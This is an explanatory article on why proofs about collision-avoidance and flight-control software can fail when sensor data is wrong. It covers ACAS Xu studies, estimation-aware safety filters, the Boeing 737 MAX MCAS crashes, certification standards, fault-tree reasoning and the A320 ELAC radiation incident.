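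The figure is an average over a model of air traffic, with noise and control errors included. It doesn't separate NMACs caused by wrong sensor data from those caused by an advisory that was wrong for the true state. Evaluators also usually compare the number of NMACs with and without the system. A system can do well overall on that measure while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the encounter where the drone turned back into the intruder's path.

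Bak and Tran simulated encounters without sensor noise, choosing starting states evenly from the whole operating range. Among aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17 encounters in 1.5 million ended in an NMAC, or about 1 in 88,000. Subtracting this rate from 1 in 10,000 would not give the contribution of noise, because the two samples contain different encounters. Measuring that contribution would require rerunning the same encounters with perfect sensors.

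The simulations also missed the more surprising failures. In 150 million same-altitude runs, the fastest drone to collide flew at 452.3 feet per second, but the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 881.6 feet per second.

### How ACAS X weighs several possible states

According to Clavière and colleagues, the state estimates fed to ACAS Xu come from the transponder and from sensors such as radar and cameras. A tracker smooths out noise by combining the measurements over time, but a forged transponder signal would also enter the tracker.

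The tracker is an unscented Kalman filter. A Kalman filter predicts the next state from the aircraft's motion, corrects the prediction with each new measurement, and keeps track of how uncertain the result is. The unscented version represents this uncertainty with a small set of possible states, each with a weight. The system then chooses the advisory a that minimizes

Σ b(sᵢ) · Q(sᵢ, a)

where sᵢ is a possible state, b(sᵢ) is its weight, and Q is the cost from the table or network. Jia and Rinard point out that this is why the networks learned to reproduce the scores and not just the winning advisory.

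The weighting lets an unlikely but dangerous possibility affect the decision. It should also make reversals less frequent, because one noisy reading shifts the weights slightly instead of replacing the whole state. A real ACAS Xu may therefore handle noise better than HorizontalCAS did with widened cells.

It also means that a property proved for every single state may not hold for the combined decision. Here is an example with invented costs, in which the intruder is equally likely to be slightly left or slightly right of straight ahead:

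| Possible state | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder slightly left | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Intruder slightly right | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Weighted cost | 5 | 7 | 7 |

In both states a turn has the lowest cost, so a property such as "not clear of conflict" holds in each. But the weighted cost is lowest for clear of conflict. The designers try to prevent this by assigning a high cost to missed alerts, but the properties that Katz and colleagues checked on one state at a time do not rule it out.

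The weights depend on the filter's model of sensor noise. If a radar consistently reports distances that are 5 percent too long, and the model doesn't include that bias, the distances in all the possible states will tend to be too long, and averaging over them won't correct the error.

### Proofs for the version with pilots

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues studied the ACAS X version that tells pilots to climb or descend. They modeled it as a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. Checking the ACAS X table directly was not feasible. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) put the number of cases at half a trillion or more in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*.

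Jeannin's group instead derived formulas for safe regions. A safe region contains the positions and speeds from which following a given advisory, in any permitted way, never leads to an NMAC. In this version, an NMAC means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives their first theorem in this form, with L standing for "the advisory is safe in the current state":

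(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The part in square brackets describes one round of the encounter, and the star means that it can repeat any number of times. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test ?L or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. The theorem guarantees that no collision ("nocol") occurs, provided the initial conditions hold and the first advisory is safe.

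The proof assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed and that the pilot accelerates toward the advised climb rate with at least a quarter of gravity. Cleaveland and colleagues removed the first restriction by modeling the encounter as a game in which the intruder can maneuver within stated limits and interfere with the escape. They proved that the pilot always has a maneuver that avoids a collision, as long as the drone or airliner starts in the corresponding safe region and can out-accelerate the intruder.

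Both versions apply the test to the true distance, altitude difference and speeds, but an aircraft in service would have to apply it to estimates. Because the formulas contain the size of the protected zone as a variable, engineers could allow for a fixed altitude error of 100 feet by extending the zone by 100 feet above and below. Errors in climb rate are harder to allow for because their effect accumulates. An error of 5 feet per second becomes an altitude error of 100 feet after 20 seconds.

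### Putting estimation error into the guarantee

Several recent methods start from the estimated state instead of the true state. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) adapts Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, whose standard form assumes that the state is known exactly. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game against a worst-case opponent and computes the set of states from which the opponent can force a collision. A safety filter lets the normal controller run until the system reaches the edge of this unsafe set, then takes over.

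Paudel and Borquez add the error covariance, the estimator's own measure of its uncertainty, to the state. They enlarge the collision zone by κ times the largest standard deviation of the position error, and let the opponent choose, within limits, how each new measurement shifts the estimate. They tested this method on a simulated chase between two vehicles of equal speed, with deliberately large noise. The ranges below cover three levels of initial uncertainty, with 7,500 runs at each.

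| Safety filter | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the filter took over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4–31.4% | – |
| Standard, treating the estimate as exact | 24.3–30.4% | 19.7–22.8% |
| Standard, with the larger of two fixed margins | 4.1–7.2% | 52.7–85.5% |
| Estimation-aware | 0.1–2.5% | 91.3–100% |

The standard filter hardly helped because it took over when the pursuer was already too close. The estimation-aware filter prevented most collisions but took over in nearly every run.

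With κ = 3 and two position coordinates, the theorem guarantees that the true state is safe with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−4.5), or 98.9 percent, at any given instant. This guarantee doesn't cover a whole flight. Adding the 1.1 percent risks at separate instants gives a bound on the total risk that reaches 100 percent after about 90 instants. The actual risk may be far lower, but Paudel and Borquez leave a guarantee for the whole trajectory to future work. They also approximated the unsafe set with a neural network. In a comparison with a more direct numerical solution, the network marked 4 to 8.5 percent of the unsafe set as safe, and the theorem doesn't cover that error.

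The new sensor assumption is that the estimator's errors follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centered on zero and that the estimator is consistent, meaning that it reports the true covariance of those errors. An upper bound on the covariance would also suffice. If the real standard deviation is twice the reported one, a margin of three reported standard deviations is only one and a half real ones, and the same formula gives 1 − e^(−1.125), or 67.5 percent.

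A guarantee without probabilities requires a known bound on the error. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) assumes known bounds on both the measurement noise and the estimator's error. The controller keeps a backup maneuver ready. It predicts the maneuver's path from the current state estimate, surrounds that path with a tube wide enough to contain the true path, and checks that the tube stays safe and ends in a region where the backup controller can keep the system safe. Under further assumptions about the backup controller, this guarantees that the true state is always safe.

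In the most general version, the tube's width grows exponentially with the length of the prediction. At an illustrative growth rate of 0.5 per second, an initial error of 1 meter becomes 148 meters after 10 seconds. Van Wijk and colleagues warn that this general bound may be impractical for some systems. They leave out disturbances such as wind to concentrate on estimation error. A stuck sensor can violate the noise bound.

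*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield, a monitor that overrides a learned controller whenever it cannot prove the next action safe. The shield uses noisy measurements to learn about the machine while it runs. In one example, a train has to stop before a certain point, but nobody knows exactly how strongly it responds to the brakes. The shield starts with cautious limits and relaxes them as acceleration measurements come in. The proof holds with a stated probability, assuming Gaussian measurement noise with zero mean and a known standard deviation.

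A constant bias breaks that assumption, and more data doesn't correct it. Suppose the train brakes at 0.9 m/s², but the sensor always reports 0.1 m/s² too much braking. Averaging removes the random noise, so the shield's estimate converges on 1.0 m/s² with increasing confidence. At 20 m/s, the shield calculates a stopping distance of 200 meters, but the train needs 222. The shield's braking check also treats the train's position and speed as exact.

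## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The sensor errors in the ACAS Xu studies were hypothetical, but real ones contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019. On each flight, an angle-of-attack vane gave a falsely high reading, and the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died.

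Boeing's certification argument for MCAS combined engineering analysis and simulator tests with assumptions about pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had accepted it. Nobody had proved mathematically that MCAS was safe. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct MCAS if it activated by mistake, so the argument did not depend on the vane always being right.

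### Why the aircraft had MCAS

In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320, Boeing chose to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, traces MCAS to this decision. The old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. At a high angle of attack, this placement tended to pitch the nose up.

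The change also affected how the controls felt. Pilots raise the nose by pulling back on the control column. For certification, the force on the column has to change smoothly during a wind-up turn, a maneuver at a high angle of attack. On the MAX, the resistance slackened as pilots pulled, so they could easily pull too far and stall the aircraft, meaning the wings would lose lift. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

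MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that carries the elevators. Pilots normally adjust the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant force on the column. MCAS uses the stabilizer to change the feel of the column. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, considered this a new use that the regulations had never accounted for (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

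Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft's stall behavior there was unacceptable with the existing speed trim system alone. The review could not rule out that MCAS and related functions now served as stall protection. If they did, certification would have been a problem, because FAA guidance did not accept a stall identification system that a single failure could trigger.

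The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original logic in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

- MCAS worked only in manual flight, with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted. (Flaps are wing panels that pilots extend for takeoff and landing.)
- If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, which varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabilizer in the nose-down direction. An uninterrupted command on the accident flights lasted nine or ten seconds.
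- When the measured angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
- The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the angle still read high five seconds after they finished trimming, MCAS issued a new nose-down command.

The aircraft had a vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings. A false reading from either vane could therefore trigger it.

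When the angle of attack really is high, MCAS stops by itself because the nose drops and the reading falls. A false reading can prevent this. If the threshold were 12 degrees (an invented figure) and the vane read 20 degrees too high, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down until the true angle fell below −8 degrees, well outside normal flight. If the reading is stuck at 70 degrees, the condition for stopping is never met, whatever the aircraft does. The pilots' own trimming also starts the countdown to the next MCAS command.

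### Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft was two months old. In the weeks before the crash, the captain's display had intermittently lost its speed and altitude indications. On 28 October 2018 the airline replaced the left vane with a used one that Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had refurbished. On the aircraft's last two flights, the left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right.

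The plane did not crash on its flight later that day. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on as the nose lifted for takeoff and stayed on for the whole flight. The computers use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so the left readings of both were lower than the right. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds and the crew trimmed it back up.

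This happened several times before the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew turned the stabilizer's trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the crew did not report the trim fault, so the next crew did not know about it.

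Flight 610 left Jakarta the next day with the same disagreement between the vanes. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. After the flaps came up, MCAS commanded nose-down trim for ten seconds. The crew countered it, and another command followed five seconds later. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS issued more than 20 commands in six minutes. The crew countered each one, but not fully toward the end. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

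The KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the replacement vane had a 21-degree calibration error. The vane contained two resolvers that measured its rotation independently, but a test at Xtra's workshop showed investigators that using a calibration instrument in the wrong mode could give both the same error. Comparing the resolvers would not have revealed the error, so this was a common-cause failure inside a single sensor. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

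The installation test should have caught the error. Lion Air's engineer used an alternative to the recommended test, which Boeing and the NTSB later found could also detect such an error. However, he did not record the results, and the photographs he gave investigators showed another aircraft.

*Boeing 737 MAX – Still Not Fixed*, a paper critical of Boeing, questions this explanation. Nobody recovered the vane, and the workshop test showed only that a miscalibration was possible. The paper also argues that a vane installed on 28 October cannot explain the faults of the previous weeks. But the flight recorder shows the 21-degree difference only after the replacement, which is strong evidence that the new vane was at fault, however the error arose. The earlier faults were plausibly caused by the vane that Lion Air removed. It had a broken wire, so one of its resolvers worked only above about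 60 °C, and the KNKT found that replacing the vane had cured the display problem.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the left vane's reading fell to 11.1 degrees, rose to 35.7, and then reached 74.5 in three-quarters of a second, which was 59.2 degrees above the right vane's reading. A simple plausibility check would probably have rejected 74.5 degrees, since an airliner in a normal climb cannot fly at such an angle. Lion Air's 20-degree error would have been harder to recognize from one vane alone, but comparing the two vanes would have exposed both errors.

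The captain's stick shaker came on, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed. After the flaps came up, MCAS commanded nose-down trim for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of it. Five seconds later, MCAS commanded nose-down trim again. The captain fully countered this second command, but the uncorrected trim from the first remained. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, judging from the flight data, used them.

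The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disconnected the electric trim while the aircraft was out of trim. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. They still had the manual trim wheel, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that it becomes harder to turn at high speed and when the aircraft is far out of trim. The training syllabus did not specifically cover this difficulty.

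The flight recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the crew had turned the power to the trim system back on. Five seconds later MCAS issued another command, the nose dropped, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left vane's reading minus right vane's | About 20° | About 20° | 59.2° |
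| First MCAS command | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Use of cutout switches | After several commands | None reported | After two commands, then apparently reversed |
| Outcome | Landed safely | 189 deaths | 157 deaths |

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, and before the Ethiopian crew's flight, the FAA issued an emergency directive about MCAS's effects. In it, the FAA described the possible signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to set the stabilizer trim switches to cutout and leave them there. The Joint Authorities Technical Review later recommended ensuring that the procedure sufficiently emphasized trimming the aircraft electrically before using the switches.

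Investigators disagree about why the Ethiopian vane failed. According to AIN's *NTSB Finds More Problems with Final Report on ET Max Crash* (2023), Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical faults present since the aircraft's production, which they said made the vane's heater fail and led to the false readings. The NTSB concluded that the vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird.

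WTOP's *US officials criticize Ethiopian report on Boeing Max crash* (2022) reports that Ethiopian officials found no evidence of a bird strike. The NTSB says that it supplied such evidence and that the Ethiopians left it out of their final report. In an unusual step, the NTSB (2022) published its comments itself. France's accident investigator, the BEA, also criticized the Ethiopian investigation, according to AirlineRatings' *More Omissions In Ethiopian 737 MAX Report*.

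*Boeing 737 MAX – Still Not Fixed* cites erratic altitude indications three months before the crash and trouble with the auxiliary power unit three days before it as evidence of an electrical cause. Neither shows that an electrical fault changed the vane's reading. The sudden jump seems to fit a broken vane better than a failed heater, since the heater's job is to keep ice off and the weather was clear. But the trace alone cannot establish the cause.

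MCAS would have responded to a false angle-of-attack reading in the same way whatever its cause, but the cause affects how much a second vane would help. If a bird hits one vane, the other normally still works, so comparing the two reveals the fault. A production fault in the electrical system could, in principle, affect both, so comparing them might not reveal it.

### The case for accepting MCAS

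Boeing's analysts had considered the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not. For the normal flight envelope (the range of speeds and maneuvers in ordinary flying), they classed it as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major failure had to be rare, but its worst expected effects were reduced control, reduced redundancy or a higher workload for the crew. The class determined how reliable the supporting equipment had to be, so the assumptions about pilots also determined how much protection MCAS needed against a faulty vane.

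The argument can be reconstructed from the accounts of the NTSB and the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

| Premise | Boeing's support for it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognize unwanted trim | Simulator tests with a moving trim wheel, heavier column and dropping nose | Crews trimmed against it but did not immediately treat it as a runaway stabilizer |
| They can restore level flight with the column or trim, without unusual skill or strength | Simulator tests and FAA requirements | One crew regained control and two did not |
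| They retrim immediately | FAA flight-test guidance | Both accident crews left some commands only partly corrected |
| They follow the runaway-stabilizer procedure if the trim continues | Pilots' training | The surviving crew did so after several commands, and the Ethiopian crew apparently reversed it |
| Repeated activations are no worse than one | The assumption that pilots fully retrim each time | The aircraft remained out of trim |
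| The cause of the activation does not change the pilots' response | None in the simulator tests | The false reading also triggered a stall warning and other alerts |

In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have but did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, which was a serious gap. The test pilots therefore had no stick shaker and no speed or altitude disagreement to deal with. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to unintended MCAS operation regardless of the cause. That would have been reasonable if the cause had no other effects in the cockpit, but it did on all three flights. The stick shaker and low airspeed reading also suggested that the aircraft was about to stall, and the correct response to a stall is to lower the nose.

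Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, taking one second to recognize the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. An uninterrupted ten-second command would move the stabilizer 2.7 degrees.

The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know in advance which failure to expect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. In Boeing's own simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never told the FAA about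 the result. One slow response does not establish how most pilots would react, but even this test pilot exceeded the assumed time by more than six seconds.

The assumption about repeated activations fails even if the pilots respond every time. Suppose each MCAS command moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot trims back 2.0. After five rounds, the aircraft is 2.5 degrees out of trim, as if the pilot had ignored one command. In simulator sessions after the Lion Air crash, investigators found that pulling on the column could not maintain altitude once short trim inputs had let the error build up.

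Boeing also did not keep its written analysis up to date with the design. It based its system safety assessment on Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E. Boeing considered the high-speed case the critical one. It had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator after the 2016 change, and they kept the same classification, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

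Another analysis covered combinations of failures across the aircraft. For the angle-of-attack system, it covered only the worst case, in which one side gives no data and the other gives false data. Boeing had already classed this case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Boeing therefore never separately evaluated the milder and more likely case of one vane giving false data, although MCAS had made that case much more dangerous.

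The review also objected to one of Boeing's probability calculations. Boeing classed an MCAS failure outside the normal flight envelope as hazardous, which required a probability of no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the failure's probability by one in a thousand, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be outside that envelope, so the failure itself could be as likely as one in ten thousand. The review's members thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

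MCAS largely followed its programmed logic on the accident flights. The flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the measured angle of attack was high, so it commanded nose-down trim, and it did so again five seconds after the pilots had finished trimming. A formal proof that the code followed these rules could have succeeded, but it would not have prevented either crash, because the vane's readings did not meet the design's requirements for sensor data.

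MCAS did violate broader requirements. According to the House committee, Boeing's design document required that MCAS have no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and that it not interfere with recovery from a dive. Those requirements concern the aircraft and its crew, so checking them would have meant analyzing what happens when the vane gives a wrong reading.

### Design, oversight, maintenance and crew

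The Joint Authorities Technical Review focuses largely on the design of MCAS, which had neither voting between sensors nor limits on its authority that matched the hazard classification. Boeing relied on pilots as the main protection before trying to remove the hazard by design, contrary to its own instructions for safe design. The review also blames the way regulators assess modified aircraft, which focuses on what has changed and what the change affects. The angle-of-attack system was the same as on the previous 737, so it fell outside their assessment, even though a new function now depended on it.

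The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing engineers, and a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA, raised concerns about MCAS's dependence on a single vane in 2015 and about false data and repeated activation in 2016. Their colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly, and in some cases dismissed them. Nobody told the FAA about them, because no rule specifically required it. The chief project engineer approved the design without knowing that MCAS depended on one vane or could activate repeatedly.

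The committee also accuses Boeing of playing down MCAS to limit certification work and pilot training. At a meeting in 2013, employees discussed the consequences of describing it as a new function. In March 2016, hours after the program's leaders had approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing replies that it told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS repeatedly over several years and called it new. Both accounts can be accurate, since the committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS from regulators, and regulators could know that MCAS existed without knowing how it could fail.

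The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly found that the FAA's specialists did not have a full picture of MCAS, because information about it was spread over many documents and went to separate groups. The FAA had also delegated much of the work to Boeing, including responsibility it had initially retained for safety documents on MCAS. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organization, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45 people, including 24 engineers. The review's members believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

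Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate that manufacturers and regulators were still using the process that had failed to catch the problem.

Indonesia's investigators gave more weight to the whole chain of events. They listed nine contributing factors, including the design, the miscalibrated vane, gaps in the maintenance records and the crew's difficulties with flying manually, following checklists and communicating, some of which had already appeared in training. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that the investigators did not rank the factors, and that investigator Nurcahyo Utomo said the crash would not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent. On this account, a correct installation test or a complete logbook entry could have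 saved flight 610 without any change to MCAS, though neither would have helped the Ethiopian flight.

According to WTOP, the NTSB accepts that MCAS played a role in the Ethiopian crash but also faults the airline's training and the crew's "inadequate use" of manual controls. The NTSB also disputes the Ethiopian finding that pilots lacked documentation on MCAS, because Boeing had sent the information to all 737 MAX operators four months before the crash. AirInsight notes, however, that the crew received no alert that the two vanes gave different readings.

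The Lion Air flight that landed safely shows that a crew could handle the failure, but Boeing's argument depended on nearly all crews doing so. If only one crew in ten lost control after such a failure, the chance of losing at least two of three flights would be about 2.8 percent. This estimate is rough because two of the flights involved the same aircraft and any similar failures that ended safely may have gone unnoticed. The NTSB accepts that training and experience affect how pilots respond, but adds that experts generally expect designers to limit the consequences of human error.

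## How aircraft certification divides software from sensors

Aircraft certification divides the safety argument for a function like MCAS among several groups. Software engineers show that the program meets its requirements, and hardware engineers show that the electronics work as designed. Other engineers have to show that the requirements suit the aircraft and that its sensors are reliable enough.

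### Which standard covers what

DO-178C, the software standard, dates from 2011. Engineers who follow it trace each requirement from the system design down to the code, then use reviews and tests to check that the code meets it. If programmers add a requirement of their own, such as filtering sensor readings to smooth them, they have to report it to the safety engineers.

The supplement DO-333 lets a formal proof replace some of these reviews and tests. A team could prove, for example, that a program never commands nose-down trim unless the measured angle of attack exceeds a threshold. The team must justify the proof's assumptions, including any limits on the input values. But a reading can be within the limits and still be false. The false reading of 74.5 degrees from the Ethiopian Airlines vane would satisfy an assumption that all readings lie between −90 and 90 degrees.

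DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware, such as a custom chip that turns a sensor's signal into a number. Compliance provides evidence that the chip converts the signal correctly, but the signal itself can still be wrong.

ARP4754B and ARP4761A, both from 2023, cover the requirements themselves. ARP4754B distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements are correct and complete. ARP4761A describes safety analysis methods. In Parnas and Madey's terms, DO-178C is about SOF, while the evidence for IN has to come mostly from work done under the two ARPs.

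### How severity sets the allowed failure rate

Rule 25.1309, part of the US regulations for large airliners, requires more harmful failures to be rarer. The failure classes and rates below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on complying with the rule, and the software levels come from DO-178C.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level |
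|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to perform all their tasks, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

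The strictest rate goes back to the Concorde program in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents occurred once per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They therefore set a target of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures combined. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them, which gave one per billion flight hours for each.

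No manufacturer can test for such a rate, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of separate parts, often assuming that the parts fail independently.

The software levels work differently, because code does not wear out and DO-178C assigns it no failure rate. The level determines how much evidence the developers must produce. DO-178C sets 26 objectives at level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

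### One reading on its way to the stabilizer

Suppose a function like MCAS moves the stabilizer when a vane reports a high angle of attack. The work divides roughly as follows.

| Step | What someone has to show | Who shows it, and how | Main standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vane turns with the airflow | It stays accurate in heat, cold, vibration and ice | Sensor supplier, with bench and environmental tests | Equipment standards, DO-160 |
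| Electronics convert the signal | The number matches the signal | Equipment supplier, with design reviews and tests | DO-254 |
| Software computes a command | The command meets the requirements for that number | Software team, with reviews, tests and proofs | DO-178C, DO-333 |
| The stabilizer moves | The requirements are right for the aircraft | Manufacturer's systems engineers, with analysis, simulators and flight tests | ARP4754B |
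| Something fails | False readings are rare enough for the harm they do | Manufacturer's safety engineers, with failure rates and fault analyses | ARP4761A, rule 25.1309 |

Safety engineers claim that false sensor readings are acceptably rare, given the harm they do. Nobody in the certification process makes the stronger claim that a particular reading is true. According to the NTSB, the manufacturer and its suppliers carry out the safety assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them.

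The engineers take the failure rate from tests and from the service record of similar vanes. They also analyze how each part can fail and look for causes that could affect several parts at once. But a general failure rate cannot show that the vane on a particular aircraft is correct today. Its accuracy also depends on maintenance, and a failure rate based only on broken vanes would have left out the miscalibrated one on Lion Air 610. The FAA's circular tells manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable maintenance errors, but it excludes sabotage from the external events they must consider and lists separate standards for information security.

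### A fault tree for one vane

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several rare failures is enough, engineers add their probabilities. If the event requires all of them, they multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A vane gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. Each false reading makes the function push the nose down, and the aircraft crashes if the pilots do not recover. If p is the probability that they fail to recover, then

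crash rate per flight hour = 10⁻⁵ × p

To keep this at or below 10⁻⁹, p must be no more than 10⁻⁴, which means the pilots can fail in no more than one case in 10,000. Showing this by experiment, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 30,000 simulator sessions without a failure, all flown by typical airline pilots who did not know what was coming.

In practice, nobody calculates p, the probability of crew error, because the FAA does not consider this feasible. Instead, specialists judge whether pilots will recognize the problem and can handle it without an excessive workload. If so, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly, which amounts to setting p to zero. If not, the manufacturer has to change the system or the pilots' task.

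The same judgment helps determine the severity class, as it did when Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation as "major". The class then determines whether one angle-of-attack vane is enough.

| Class of the false activation | Allowed rate | A vane that fails once in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | Meets the limit by itself |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Fails 100 times too often |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Fails 10,000 times too often, and the rule forbids relying on it alone |

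For a major failure, the circular often accepts a qualitative assessment or a good service record for similar equipment. A hazardous or catastrophic failure requires a detailed analysis, usually with numbers. Engineers therefore usually have to do the calculation that would reveal too much confidence in the pilots only when they already doubt that the pilots can cope.

A single failure must not cause a catastrophic failure condition, however low its calculated rate, so even a vane that failed once in 100 billion hours could not be the only safeguard. The circular makes a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree could not realistically happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies.

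The FAA also counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Suppose the function compares two vanes and shuts itself off when they disagree. If the vanes fail independently, the chance that both give false readings in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. But if one false reading in 1,000 has a cause that affects both vanes alike, the chance is 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. The manufacturer must therefore show that such common-cause failures are rare enough.

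### When the computer corrupts a true value

A correct reading can also become false after it leaves the sensor. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* (2025) identifies the flight as JetBlue 1230. French investigators, cited in Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025), reported that the aircraft descended for several seconds before the autopilot corrected the descent. The crew diverted to Tampa, and some passengers went to hospital.

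Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* reports that Airbus concluded intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A computer stores numbers as bits, and an energetic particle can flip one of them. In a simple binary format, one flipped bit can turn 5 into 69. Agreement among three vanes doesn't protect against a bit that flips after the computer has compared their readings.

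The suspected unit was version L104 of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps move the control surfaces. On 28 November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify it before the next flight. AeroMorning reported that more than 6,000 aircraft were affected. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft on the US register, but the FAA estimates that only about 550 might need the change, at three hours' work each.

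EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, warns that in the worst case the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. It lists the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation, which is Airbus's explanation.

A proof about the ELAC's source code would normally assume that memory returns whatever the program stored. Hardware and safety engineers have to justify that assumption, for example with memory that corrects flipped bits or a second channel that checks the first. Airbus referred only to critical data, which could mean sensor readings or values computed from them.

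### What changed after the 737 MAX

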